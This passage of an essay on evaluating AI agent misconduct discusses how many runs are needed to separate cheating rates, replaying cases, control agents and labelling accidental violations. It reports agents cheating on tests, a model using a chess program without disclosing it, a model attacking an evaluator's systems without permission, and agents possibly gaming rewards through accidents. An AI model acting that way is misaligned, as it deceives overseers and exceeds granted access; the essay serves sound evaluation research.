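runs of each agent. The first bracket comes from the chosen error rates, the second measures how much the results vary by chance, and the divisor is the square of the difference.

Published misconduct rates are now this low. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, reports in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and its GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1 per cent. By the same formula, telling these two rates apart would take about 16,000 runs of each model. Faisal (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the test has 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. Even 3,800 runs would require about 30 variants of every scenario, and runs of the same scenario tend to have similar results, so they provide less information than independent runs.

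The ranking of Astra above Sol therefore means very little. The gap between Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 62.8 per cent, is far too large to be due to chance, and a few dozen runs would have been enough to detect it.

Cheating rates from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) fall between these extremes. The Decoder lists rates of 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), 12.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview. About 380 runs per model are enough to distinguish GPT-5.4's rate from Claude Mythos Preview's, but distinguishing between the two OpenAI models would take about 8,000 per model.

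Sorting breaches by cause greatly reduces the number of runs needed. If reviewers could remove every breach that the environment caused, a single remaining breach would show that the agent was at fault. If an agent caused a breach in 1 per cent of runs, there would be a four-in-five chance of seeing at least one breach in 160 runs. If reviewers wrongly blamed the agent for 15 per cent of the environment's breaches, the background rate would be 0.3 per cent and the comparison would need about 1,200 runs of each agent, which is still less than a third of 3,800.

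### Replaying the refund

To sort breaches, evaluators need a record of both what the agent saw and what was true. Anthropic separates the transcript, which records everything that happened during a run, from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. In the kettle case, the shop should also keep snapshots of the account at 14:02:10 and 14:02:18. Timestamps alone can mislead, because a clock that is off by five seconds could put the colleague's refund before the agent's check. The version numbers 17 and 18 show the order without relying on a clock.

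Evaluators can then replay the case with the colleague's refund removed. If the agent still breaks the policy, the change is no excuse. If the breach disappears, the change was a cause, but that doesn't yet clear the agent, which may never have looked for earlier refunds. A further replay settles this by moving the colleague's refund to before the agent's check:

| Change removed | Change moved before the check | Likely explanation |
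|---|---|---|
| Keeps the policy | Refuses the refund | The gap caused the breach |
| Keeps the policy | Pays anyway | The agent ignores earlier refunds |
| Breaks the policy | Either | The agent would have broken it anyway |

Each replay needs several runs, because language models do not always act the same way twice. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on a coding benchmark and found that a score from one run per task could vary by 2.2 to 6 percentage points depending on which run they picked.

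Evaluators can also rerun a case with a clearer rule. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) asked OpenAI's Astra to show its own ability at chess, and Astra used a chess program in all 20 attempts without disclosing it. After Hoang defined "your own ability" as Astra's own reasoning, it used the program in none of five attempts. The vague rule seems to explain much of the behaviour, though not the failure to disclose it. Five attempts is a small sample, however, and an agent that cheated 40 per cent of the time would still have about an 8 per cent chance of not cheating in any of them.

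A control agent measures how many breaches the environment causes by itself. It can be a simple script that always follows the policy, based on the information it has read. In the shop, if the script pays twice in 2 per cent of runs, careful agents will pay twice at that rate too. The script must wait as long as the real agent takes to think, or it will encounter fewer changes. It should also run on the same machines, since *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports that differences in computing resources alone changed scores on one benchmark by 6 percentage points.

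Replays often reveal more than one cause. *CARE* (2026) describes a real customer-service agent that kept working on an old order after the customer had corrected it. The agent acknowledged the mistake in its written reply, but its confirmation card still showed the old order, which the company's lookup tool had also kept returning. In another case, the agent looked evasive because it never told a customer the status of a refund. The tool had returned no order number, and the company's instructions allowed the agent only to ask which order the customer meant.

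### A label for unchosen violations

If a log's only labels are "compliant" and "misconduct", reviewers have to misdescribe the kettle refund. A separate label for violations the agent did not choose needs a test that reviewers can apply. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) supplies part of one by counting an action as stale if it was valid on the screen the agent saw but invalid on the screen the action reached. Reviewers should also ask whether the agent had a practical chance to look again, and whether it stopped once it knew of the change.

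Whether a violation was an accident should be judged separately for each action, because one run can contain both an accident and real misconduct. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a security test that was impossible to solve because staff had set it up wrongly. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems. The model failed the test because of the faulty set-up, but it had no permission to attack AISI's systems.

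Developers have a reason to overuse the label, since every breach they move into it lowers their published misconduct rate. Abolishing the label and counting every breach, as in strict liability, would push developers to fix their tools, and the shop loses €80 however the breach is classified. But it would also make a careful agent in a busy call centre look worse than a careless one that works on accounts nobody else touches. Publishing the total alongside the breakdown would still push developers to fix their tools, and would let readers tell these two agents apart.

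Outside reviewers should decide the doubtful cases without knowing whose agent they are judging. Dong and colleagues had two groups of people label runs without seeing each other's answers or those of the AI judges. They also allowed "unclear" as a verdict, and this was the verdict for 3.3 per cent of runs. In OpenAI's audit, five engineers examined each flagged task and formed their own view before reading the automated analysis. Hiding the developer's identity is harder, because an agent's writing style may reveal it.

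Reviewers also need a standard written before the results are known. Under the rubric in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, running out of time is the agent's error if its strategy was inefficient, but not if the task was infeasible. A developer that controls the logs and has not kept them should get a finding no more favorable than "unclear". Canadian defendants similarly have to prove that they took reasonable care.

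The control agent provides a strong check on the developer's claims. If it commits unchosen violations in 2 per cent of runs and the developer claims 4 per cent for its own agent, something about the developer's agent is causing the extra accidents. That agent may be reading accounts too early, or it may have learned that accidents increase its reward, as Pac-Man did with the power pellet. About 1,100 runs of each agent would be enough to detect a difference of that size.
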